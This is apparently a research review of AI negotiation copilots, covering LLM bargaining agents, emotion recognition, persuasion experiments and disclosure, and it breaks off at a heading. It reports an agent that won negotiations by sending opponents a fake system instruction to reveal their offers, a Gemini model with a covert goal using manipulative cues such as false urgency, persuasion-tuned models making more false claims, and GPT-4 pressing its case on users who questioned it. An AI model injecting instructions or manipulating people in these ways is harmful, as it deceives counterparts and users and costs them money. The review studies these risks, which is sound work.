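An AI car seller did worse when Cosentino and colleagues gave it the buyer's priorities. They scored each ten-term deal for both agents, from 0, where the agent would walk away, to 1, its ideal. The seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The total rose slightly, but that doesn't by itself show that the information created value and the buyer captured it.

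But these averages seem to cover only completed deals, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. If each failure counts as 0, the seller's extra knowledge helped neither side on average, since the buyer's average stays at about 0.56 and the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31.

In their written reasoning, the agents identified the other side's priorities early and with reasonable accuracy, but they then made concessions without getting much in return. When the two sides wanted different features, the buyer usually got its choice, and sellers who gave way didn't get a noticeably higher price. When Cosentino and colleagues made both agents state what they would give and what they wanted back before each offer, the deals became no more efficient, and among agents who knew each other's priorities, failures rose from 13% to 20%.

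Newer models have the same problem. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), sellers with better information than the buyer got the smaller share of the surplus. The buyer's lead was 41% of the available surplus when Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides and 19% when GPT-5.5 did. Better-informed buyers also did worse than sellers. Nearly all of these negotiations ended in a deal, so the informed side wasn't losing out by being too stubborn to agree.

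More capable models seem to waste less of the surplus. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), flagship models achieved about 99% of the possible joint surplus, compared with about 91% for the baseline models. The parties can still split this larger surplus very unevenly.

A copilot with these habits can still put the counterpart at a disadvantage, even though it is a poor adviser. It might correctly tell the salesperson that the manager cares most about an early start, then suggest offering it for free. Following that suggestion would do the manager little harm, but the salesperson can ignore it and use what the copilot said about the manager to ask for a higher price in exchange for a Thursday start.

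### Warmth and dominance

The tone of the advice can also affect whether the parties reach a deal and on what terms. The best evidence comes from an MIT competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Participants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the negotiators ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the differences between them came from the instructions. The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest.

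Warm agents reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, they also created more value and earned more for themselves, because their negotiations broke down less often. When they did reach a deal, however, they claimed less of the value than colder agents did. Dominant agents claimed more in completed deals, but those deals created less value overall. The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

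The competition's examples show how easily the two styles combine. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose creator told it to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim much value. "Therapist 2.0" did far better with instructions to build rapport as a therapist would, then use everything it learned by listening to get "every drop of value you can".

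Therapist 2.0 also left its counterparts with a good impression, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a counterpart got a good deal. A manager who pays a sympathetic salesperson $11,300 may be happier than one who pays a curt salesperson $10,700.

Some of the competition's lessons don't apply to negotiations with people. An agent called "Inject+Voss" claimed more value than any other by sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to reveal their planned offers. A human buyer would probably find this odd. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other is cold or disrespectful. The manager whose contract ends on Friday is partly in that position.

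Harang Ju, another member of the MIT team, designed an experiment much closer to a real copilot. According to the Program on Negotiation's summary from its March 2025 summit, Ju paired people online and gave some of them live AI suggestions for their chat messages. One version of the AI was designed only to make the wording fluent, while others added warmth or dominance. Ju preregistered two predictions: that the suggestions would improve both the deals and how fair people thought the deals were, and that the best style would depend on the user. The summary includes no results.

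### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what people were bargaining over. The 2019 coach dealt with only a price and a few extras, while Parmar and Silpasuwanchai's display dealt with up to seven issues on which the right exchange could help both sides. The same software could take value from a counterpart when there is little to bargain over besides price, and create value when there are more issues to trade.

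The effect on the deal also depends on how closely the user follows the advice. Sellers using the 2019 coach often repeated its wording, while Zhu and colleagues' players edited or ignored much of the advice they got. In their game, this probably left everyone worse off, because the larger trades the AI suggested tended to be better for both traders. In a sales call, the same reluctance might protect the counterpart if the user refuses to read out a false deadline.

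In these experiments, everyone who received live help was typing or choosing moves on a screen, usually with time to reread a suggestion. People on a call have only a few seconds, so some will ignore the copilot and others will repeat whatever it shows them. An average over both groups could easily look like no effect.

Real money might change the results again. In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Deng (2026) registered a field experiment that offers AI help to real buyers on Xianyu, a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. Unlike the buyers in the 2019 test, they will keep what they buy.

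Until there are results from settings like that, the number of issues being negotiated is probably the best guide to whether the user's gain comes from the other side. Two strangers haggling over a used car have little to trade except the price, so unless the copilot helps save a deal that would have failed, most of the buyer's gain will come from the seller. A supplier contract also covers volumes, delivery dates and payment terms, which leaves much more room for both companies to gain. A salary negotiation can resemble either case, depending on whether the boss will discuss anything besides salary.

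## What software can tell from a voice or a face

In the software example, the copilot got the Friday deadline from the manager's words. Some systems are also designed to analyze how a person speaks and looks. This could be useful in bargaining, because negotiators may have less control over their tone than over their words.

### From a sound to a suggestion

Sentiment analysis infers mood from words alone. If the manager says "Fine, eleven thousand, then", it can't tell from the transcript whether the manager is relieved or bitter. Emotion recognition uses the voice or the face, often together with the words. The EU AI Act treats the two differently.

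Software starts by measuring signals such as pitch, loudness, pace and the length of pauses in the voice, and muscle movement in the face. Psychologists describe facial movement with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number, such as 4 for a lowered brow and 12 for raised corners of the mouth. These codes don't indicate what the person feels. Software can assign them automatically. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), it matched human experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed, front-facing images. In a 2017 contest that used everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%, so software can misidentify a movement even before it tries to infer an emotion.

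Next, the system turns the signal into a label or a score. Older systems calculated features such as average pitch and trained a classifier on them, while many newer ones feed the sound into a language model. *From Generative to Discriminative* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. A speech encoder converts the recording into a sequence of lists of numbers, and a small network translates these into a form that the language model can process alongside the transcript and the previous remark. The model combines these inputs into a single list of numbers, and the system picks the emotion whose learned pattern matches that list most closely. If the four patterns are angry, happy, sad and neutral, the system always picks one of them, even if the speaker is just tired. Other systems give a score instead, for example on a scale from calm to excited.

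Finally, the copilot has to turn the label into advice such as "hold firm", and this step may be the weakest. Suppose the software correctly labels the manager as tense. If the manager is worried about Friday, the firm may be willing to pay more, and the advice could work. But the manager would get the same label if the price were close to their limit, and then the advice could lose the sale.

### The dispute about faces

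People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the commonly expected face, such as a scowl for anger or a smile for happiness, in only about 22% of emotional episodes. The average correlation between the face and the measured emotion was 0.31.

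People make the expected facial expressions much more reliably when researchers ask them to pose than when they feel the emotion. Poses may mainly show what people believe about expressions, so software trained on them could be learning a stereotype. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the smile that supposedly marks real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were.

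Defenders of inference from faces reply that this tests too simple a theory. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro had already accepted that no set of facial movements matches every experience of an emotion. They argue that each emotion has typical patterns, with variation around them. Keltner also co-wrote a reply to an earlier newspaper article by Barrett, objecting that it misled the public about the science.

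Some later work looks for finer patterns than six basic expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, take a middle position, in which parts of an expression reflect the person's appraisal of an event and observers infer the emotion from those appraisals. Appraisals could suit bargaining better than emotion labels, since a salesperson would learn more from knowing that a price surprised the manager than from the word "fear".

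How people read a face depends heavily on context. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions. They portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate consistency. Viewers judged the faces differently when they also read the scenarios.

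Both sides accept that faces carry some information. The 22% figure doesn't show how much, because that also depends on how often people scowl when they aren't angry. A scowl is strong evidence of anger if people scowl in 22% of angry moments and 2% of others, but it is worthless as evidence if they scowl in 22% of both. Barrett and colleagues note that most studies don't report this second rate. Without it, a low hit rate doesn't refute limited inference, and a company selling face-reading software can't show that its product works.

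### Accuracy on acted and natural speech

Voice systems recognize emotions best when actors perform them. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 with words alone and with words plus sound. On acted sentences written to express one of six emotions, adding the sound raised accuracy from 81.4% to 90.7%. On dialogue from the television series *Friends*, with seven possible labels, it lowered accuracy from 60.6% to 54.0%. A shorter prompt produced smaller changes in the same directions. On unscripted monologues from online videos, the model gave no usable answer for about one clip in seven.

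Watawana and colleagues found a similar gap. They measured macro F1, a score out of 100 that gives rare emotions the same weight as common ones. On acted conversations with four possible emotions, their system scored 72.8 from the voice alone and 77.0 with the transcript and the previous remark. On the *Friends* dialogue, it scored 33.3 from the voice alone. A correct transcript raised that to 48.6, but one made by speech-recognition software raised it only to 37.1. The software got about a third of the words wrong, partly because many clips had been cut too short. A copilot depends on the same kind of software, so poor audio can make both the voice and the transcript less reliable.

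*Friends* is still scripted, and unscripted speech brings further problems. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) lists differences between speakers, background noise and the fact that most natural speech is neutral or only weakly emotional. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) describes a 2025 competition that used spontaneous speech from podcasts, with eight possible labels including contempt and neutral. The winning system, *MEDUSA* (2025), was right 43.2% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

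An accuracy figure can also hide how little a system detects. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) tested two systems on recordings of real patients and reported 61.5% accuracy. But 58.5% of the recordings were neutral, so software that labelled every recording "neutral" would have been almost as accurate. The same predictions scored 87.2% on a measure that also counts each emotion the software correctly rules out. A vendor could truthfully quote that figure, even though the systems were poor at finding the rarer emotions a salesperson would care about.

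All these scores depend on whose labels count as correct. Most large datasets use labels from outside observers, but a copilot's user wants to know what the counterpart actually feels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people in customer-service conversations labelled their own emotions, and then other people labelled the same messages. Agreement between the two sets of labels was about 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The observers saw desire in some messages whose writers reported feeling neutral, and a salesperson could easily mistake such a message for a buying signal.

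*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found that models trained on observers' labels did worse at predicting what speakers said they felt. The models predicted fairly well how pleasant a feeling was when the topic mattered to the speaker, but they largely failed to predict speakers' own ratings of how calm or excited they were. This is a problem for stress detection, because stress largely means being keyed up.

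### How anger affects bargaining

Even a modestly accurate system might be useful if emotions revealed how much a counterpart would concede. In *The Interpersonal Effects of Anger and Happiness in Negotiations* (2004), Van Kleef, De Dreu and Manstead found that people conceded more to an angry opponent than to a happy one. Van Kleef's thesis, *Emotion in social conflict* (2004), describes the three experiments in detail.

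In the first study, 128 students thought they were selling mobile phones to another participant, but the buyer was a computer program. They bargained over price, warranty and service for up to 760 points. After three of the six rounds, the sellers saw comments that the buyer supposedly didn't know they could read. Some read "This offer makes me really angry", some read that the buyer was happy, and others saw no emotion. The buyer's offers were the same in every condition.

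Sellers demanded an average of 490 points from an angry buyer, 553 from a happy buyer and 540 from one who expressed no emotion. Ten points were worth about a dollar on the price, so sellers asked an angry buyer for roughly $6 less than a happy one on a phone costing $110 to $150. Sellers facing an angry buyer demanded less even though they reported feeling angrier themselves.

The second experiment, with 103 students, tested why. The sellers estimated the worst terms the buyer would accept, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers meant a tougher buyer. They rated angry buyers at 8.27 and happy ones at 7.29, which suggests they took anger as a sign that the buyer had less room to move. When the buyer made only small concessions, sellers came down by 240 points for an angry buyer and 73 for a happy one. When the buyer made large concessions, the emotion had no reliable effect, presumably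 because the sellers could already see that they could get a good deal.

The third experiment is closest to using a copilot. Its 77 sellers saw the buyer's private comments as well as the messages the buyer deliberately sent. When the messages were cheerful, sellers demanded 465 points if the private comments were angry and 541 if they were happy. When the messages were angry, the private comments made no difference. A copilot that detects anger behind a polite manner would put its user in the position of the sellers who saw cheerful messages and angry private comments.

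However, the extra knowledge didn't help the sellers. The program followed a fixed series of offers, so its anger had no bearing on what it would accept, and sellers who conceded gave points away. A human buyer's anger might be a real warning or an act. If sellers widely used copilots that detect anger, buyers would have more reason to fake it.

Later research suggests a smaller and less dependable effect. *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 67 papers with 15,462 participants. After a correction for missing studies, anger increased concessions by about a quarter of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42). The effect varied with culture and relative power. For example, in *Cultural Variance in the Interpersonal Effects of Anger in Negotiations*, anger won larger concessions from European Americans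 but smaller ones from Asian and Asian American negotiators.

The label "angry" also leaves out most of what a user would need to predict how people will respond to the anger. *Everything in moderation* (2018) found that intense anger won less than moderate anger because people thought intense anger was inappropriate. Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) argued that the effect depends on whether a negotiator directs the emotion at the other person or at the problem. People can also concede while hiding resentment. In Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef's experiments in *Beyond negotiated outcomes*, people conceded openly to angry opponents and then sabotaged them covertly.

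### What a stress detector would add

Suppose the manager has offered $11,000 for the software. The salesperson's reservation price is $9,000, so accepting would bring a surplus of $2,000. The salesperson could instead insist on $11,500. Assume the manager will walk away if $11,000 is already close to the firm's limit, and will pay otherwise.

The salesperson thinks there is a 30% chance that the manager is near the limit. Insisting on $11,500 would bring an average of $1,750 (70% of $2,500), so accepting is better. Insisting is worthwhile only if the chance is below 20%.

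Now add a stress detector. Its hit rate, h, is how often it gives an alarm when the manager is near the limit. Its false-alarm rate, f, is how often it gives one when the manager isn't. If p is the salesperson's belief before the reading, Bayes' rule gives the belief after an alarm:

P(near limit | alarm) = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

To use invented rates, a weak detector might have a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. In 100 such negotiations, the manager would be near the limit in 30, and the detector would raise an alarm in 18 of them. It would also raise an alarm in 28 of the other 70, so only 18 of the 46 alarms, or 39%, would be correct.

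| | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of being near the limit after an alarm | 39% | 79% |
| Chance of being near the limit after no alarm | 22% | 5% |
| Seller's average surplus with the best use of the reading | $2,000 | $2,255 |

With the weak detector, the chance stays above 20% whether or not there is an alarm. The salesperson should accept $11,000 either way, so the detector is worth nothing. The strong detector is worth $255 per negotiation because the salesperson can safely insist on $11,500 when there is no alarm.

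A weak detector can still help someone who is close to undecided. If the salesperson had started at 25% instead of 30%, getting no alarm would lower the chance to 18%, just enough to justify insisting. The weak detector would then be worth $25 per negotiation.

Trusting the detector too much costs more than that. Suppose the salesperson starts at 30% and insists whenever the detector raises no alarm. In 100 negotiations, this wins an extra $500 in 42 and loses the sale in 12. The gains come to $21,000 and the losses to $24,000, so the salesperson would do better without the detector. In those 12 cases the manager also loses a deal they were willing to make.

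False alarms cost money too. The manager's real limit in the example is $12,000, so insisting on $11,500 would have worked. If the manager sounded tense because of Friday, even the strong detector might raise a false alarm, and the salesperson would miss out on $500.

### Whether the voice adds to the words

Emotion recognition is most useful in conversations where the words reveal little. Jing and Laban cite the *Friends* line "Oh, that's so Monica", which can be warm or sarcastic depending on the delivery. In almost a quarter of the *Friends* lines where words and voice conflicted, the voice conveyed the right emotion and the transcript was misleading. A guarded negotiator may well produce more lines like these than an actor reading emotional sentences.

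Current models are poor at recognizing emotion from the sound of a voice. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences with different emotions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 34.9% of the emotions from the sound, about twice what it would have got by always choosing the most common one. On sarcastic and ironic speech it got 36.9%, slightly less than it would have got by that method. On laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds it got 15.7%. Newer models may do better, but Jing and Laban's 2026 results suggest the problem remains. When they gave gpt-audio-1.5 the preceding lines of *Friends* dialogue, it scored 57.5% from the words alone and 56.5% when it also had the sound.

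A model that relies on the words can also lead its user to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the manager says, "Eleven is as high as I can go", and that buyers near their limit are twice as likely to say this as other buyers. The salesperson's belief that the manager is near the limit should rise from 30% to 46%. If the copilot then displays a stress alarm and the salesperson treats it as new evidence from the weak detector, that belief will rise to 56%. But if only the words of that sentence triggered the alarm, the belief should stay at 46%.

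None of these studies compared live negotiators who had only the counterpart's words with others who also had a reading of the voice or face. Van Kleef's experiments come closest, but they supplied the emotion as a typed statement, without the errors a detector would make. It is therefore unknown whether emotion recognition would improve a copilot's advice. Emotion recognition seems least likely to help when the counterpart has already said what worries them, as the manager did by mentioning Friday.

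## What persuasion experiments show, and how far they apply

In nearly all of the many experiments on AI persuasion, the AI speaks directly to the person it is trying to influence. A copilot instead makes suggestions to its user, who may shorten them, deliver them badly or leave them out, as players in the trading game often did. The counterpart hears the user, who has an obvious interest in the deal.

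Most of the experiments also concern political opinions, although one studied people shopping for books. Negotiators probably resist persuasion more than people discussing politics do, because an office manager who agrees to a higher price has to pay it, while someone who changes their mind about rail funding pays nothing.

Persuasion can still affect a price by changing what a party believes about its alternatives. Suppose the copilot prompts the salesperson to say that the rival charges an extra $400 for phone support, which the manager's firm needs. If the claim is true, the manager's reservation price should rise from $12,000 to $12,400. If it is false, the manager may believe it anyway and agree to pay $12,200, which leaves the firm $200 worse off than if the manager had walked away.

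### What makes an AI persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Participants rated a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it in an online chat with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation. For the most advanced models, it was roughly 9 to 12 points.

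The experiments then varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

| Change | Effect without the change | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model (open-source models) | 7.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Training the model with ten times more computing power | 10.6 points | 1.6 points |
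| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 points | 0.4 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This is a form of post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, but the reward model added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models. A sales software company could apply the same method to recorded calls, much as researchers used old chats to develop the 2019 seller's coach.

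Prompting increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective of the eight prompts was an instruction to present facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Two techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may work better for a human, since people may see an AI as less empathetic. A salesperson also asks questions to learn things like the Friday deadline, and the experiments didn't measure that benefit.

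Facts probably also persuade when a copilot supplies them to a person in a negotiation. A fact about a rival's fees can change the manager's mind whether it comes from a chatbot or a salesperson, and it is short enough for the salesperson to repeat. People in the whispering-headset experiment had little trouble repeating facts an AI had just given them. A copilot would help most when the user doesn't already know the answer, such as when a buyer asks a new salesperson about a competitor.

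The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the effect reached 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell, but it became no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims. If so, a company that trains a copilot solely to win sales could end up with one that suggests false claims, without anyone intending it.

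### Whether it helps to know the person

Companies that sell research briefs on a counterpart presumably expect that knowing the person will make the seller more persuasive. The evidence is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and West had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the persuaders personal information about their opponent. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with this information had a 64.4% success rate and 81.2% higher odds of persuading than a human without it. Both figures express the same result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a 64.4% chance.

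That comparison is between an AI with personal information and a human without it, so the advantage may come partly from the AI and partly from the information. Isolating the value of the information requires comparing the same persuader with and without it.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that in four studies by Matz and colleagues (2024), with 1,788 participants, written messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's preferences had more influence than untailored ones. But Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage in *Testing Theories of Political Persuasion Using AI* (2025). They assigned nearly 3,700 Americans to a control group or to one of four attempts to change their views on immigration or school teaching, as Petrova (2026) explains in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*. One group read a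 single generic argument, and another read an argument tailored to their demographic details. The other two chatted with the AI, either in a debate or in an interview that encouraged them to persuade themselves. On average, opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 points, and none of the more elaborate methods beat the generic argument.

This result is consistent with a small benefit from tailoring. If both studies divided their participants equally, each group had about 370 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues had a large enough sample and estimated the benefit at 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Their models received the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also nine details such as age, education and party. No method of using this information increased the effect by more than one point.

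The two teams' results differ more sharply on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatting with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, while Argyle and colleagues found no difference. One possible reason is that the arguments in Argyle's study had the same content in every group. If conversation persuades mainly by letting the AI present more facts, keeping the facts constant would remove most of its advantage.

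This evidence gives weak support for using a copilot to profile the counterpart's personality or background and adjust the pitch. The AI in these experiments used personal information to choose an argument, whereas a seller can use the Friday deadline to decide how much to charge. A salesperson who knows about the deadline can still hold out for $11,300 even if tailored arguments have no effect.

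### Manipulative cues and their effects

An AI can be persuasive without being manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports Google DeepMind experiments designed to measure the two separately, with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one option. The others chatted with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of promoting an option. In half of these chats, the researchers prompted the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the other half, they didn't mention the cues and instructed the model not to deceive anyone.

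The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt either their own perception or the world around them. They counted cues only in the public policy chats. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when the prompt asked for them and in 8.8% when the model had only the covert goal. A copilot told only to close the sale might therefore produce some manipulative suggestions too.

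Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is interference with someone's reasoning, and it occurs even if the manipulation fails. Outcome harm occurs when the manipulation succeeds and leaves the person with a belief or choice that is bad for them. Suppose the salesperson falsely says the discount expires tonight. If the manager ignores this and pays $11,000 as planned, there is only process harm. If the manager panics and pays $11,300, there is also an outcome harm of $300.

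Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, but researchers need something they can measure. For process harm, they measured the rate of manipulative cues, or manipulative propensity. For outcome harm, they measured persuasive efficacy, which is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted on them after talking to the AI than after reading the cards. Efficacy is a loose measure of harm because good arguments also change people's minds.

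The AI had its clearest effects in the investment task. Participants divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one. The AI or the cards then promoted one of the funds, and participants divided the money again. They could then stake a small cash bonus on their choice. The percentages below are calculated from the published counts.

| Result in the investment task | Cards | AI with covert goal only | AI told to use manipulative cues |
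|---|---|---|---|
| Moved strongly towards the promoted fund, among those who didn't already oppose it | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Switched to the promoted fund, among those who had preferred the other | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked bonus money on their choice | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Asked to consult a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |

Both versions of the AI did reliably better than the cards, except on requests to consult an adviser. Telling the model to manipulate made a reliable difference only in the first row.

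Much of the AI's advantage in that row comes from how little the investment cards moved people. In the health task, the cards produced strong movement in 58% of the comparable group, and the AI that was told to manipulate produced it in 59%. The AI therefore had almost no advantage on health, even though it moved a larger share of people there than in the investment task. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards more convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

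In the public policy task, the model used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies when the prompt asked for them, but it was not reliably more persuasive. One likely reason is that the cues had opposing effects. Participants were less likely to move toward the AI's position in chats where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in chats where it maligned others or made participants doubt the world around them. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common cues, so the extra manipulation included many of them. The model also made ordinary arguments with either prompt, and these may account for most of the persuasion.

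We can't conclude that fear and guilt backfire, because the researchers didn't assign individual cues at random. The model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also used another language model to identify the cues. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

These results mean that counting manipulative phrases in a copilot's suggestions wouldn't show how much money counterparts lose. A suggestion can interfere with the manager's reasoning and still fail, or contain none of the eight cues and still lead to a bad deal. Akbulut and colleagues also note that they studied only cases where the model was the manipulator, not cases where a person uses AI to manipulate someone else.

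### When a person has to deliver the words

An AI chatbot can write several paragraphs in a second, which no person can match. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how much this speed matters. They had AI models and people try to change strangers' opinions on British policy by text chat. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had an average of eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points.

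The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and were almost instant. In a second study, the researchers limited some of the AI's replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI then did no better than the debaters, who had also had some coaching by then (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). A copilot's user faces a similar limit, because a 294-word reply would take almost two minutes to say aloud at a typical rate of about 150 words a minute, and few buyers would listen for that long. Much of the AI's advantage in these chats would therefore probably disappear in a sales call.

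Typing may have held the debaters back more than speaking would, though, since a 54-word reply takes only about 22 seconds to say. The debaters also seem to have persuaded more with each fact. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI but, judging from the published figures, made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, compared with the AI's 12 or so. If people persuade more with each fact, a copilot might need to supply only a few good ones.

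The coaching gave weak evidence that AI can make people more persuasive. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their old conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval (−0.5 to 2.5) that includes zero.

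The debaters received this training between conversations and had to remember it. Live suggestions wouldn't require memory, but the experiment couldn't test them because Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI text out of the human messages. They also note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested. The results for the 2019 seller's coach are more encouraging for live help because it raised prices, but its users could type its suggestions almost word for word.

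A person can also influence the result by choosing among suggestions. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people picked the most persuasive of several AI drafts to show to others. The chosen drafts were not significantly more persuasive than unselected ones. But readers still saw the AI's wording, so the experiment didn't measure what is lost when a salesperson paraphrases a suggestion from memory while the buyer is talking.

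The AI also outperformed people at getting participants to give money, which shows that it could affect behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. However, the stakes were tiny, and giving a few pence to a children's charity is easier than paying a supplier more.

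Most of the AI's effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months after the political chats. This is less reassuring in a negotiation than in politics, where voters can reconsider before the next election. A manager who signs a two-year contract is still bound by it after changing their mind.

The people in these chats were also poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the other person thought they had been lied to. A buyer with money at stake may check claims more carefully, but a manager whose contract ends on Friday has little time to do so.

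A copilot addresses its user directly, so experiments with chatbots may apply more to the user than to the counterpart. MIT Sloan describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its suggestions, it often pressed its case, which the article calls "persuasion bombing". A salesperson who doubts a tactic could meet the same response. This seems most likely before a call, since there is little time to argue with a copilot during one. For example, the salesperson might ask whether it is fair to let the talks run on until Thursday evening, and the copilot might give several good reasons to do it.

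## What the counterpart notices, and what disclosure changes

Hiding a copilot helps the user only if the counterpart fails to notice it and would act differently if they knew. People seem to be very bad at noticing copilots. How they react to being told depends mostly on whether they learn anything they didn't already know.

### Noticing borrowed words

The social psychologist Stanley Milgram trained people to hold conversations by repeating words that someone else fed them through a hidden audio link. The people they talked to reliably failed to notice. *The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) describes this failure, which Milgram called the "cyranic illusion" after the play in which Cyrano de Bergerac supplies a handsome suitor with his lines.

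People may not notice that a machine is choosing a speaker's words. Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, had 41 people talk for ten minutes with what they thought was another participant, while a chatbot chose every word of the replies. Of the 21 who read the replies on a screen, 14 said afterwards that they had been talking to a computer. Only three of the 20 who heard a graduate student speak the replies in person said the same.

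However, 15 of those 20 suspected that the student was acting or following a script. The chatbots of the time often gave odd replies, and the student took an average of four to six seconds to answer. A current copilot suggests more sensible lines, and its user can ignore the bad ones, so a counterpart would have less reason to be suspicious.

A pause may be the best remaining clue that a negotiator is using an AI copilot. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), people who had talked with an AI agent on video said that its face, voice and lag revealed that it was an AI. A copilot's user has a real face and voice, so of those clues only the lag remains. Glasses like those in *SocialMind* (2024) also remove the need to glance at a second screen, because they display live suggestions while the wearer keeps eye contact. But a pause is ambiguous, since the negotiator may just be thinking.

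### The book-shopping experiment

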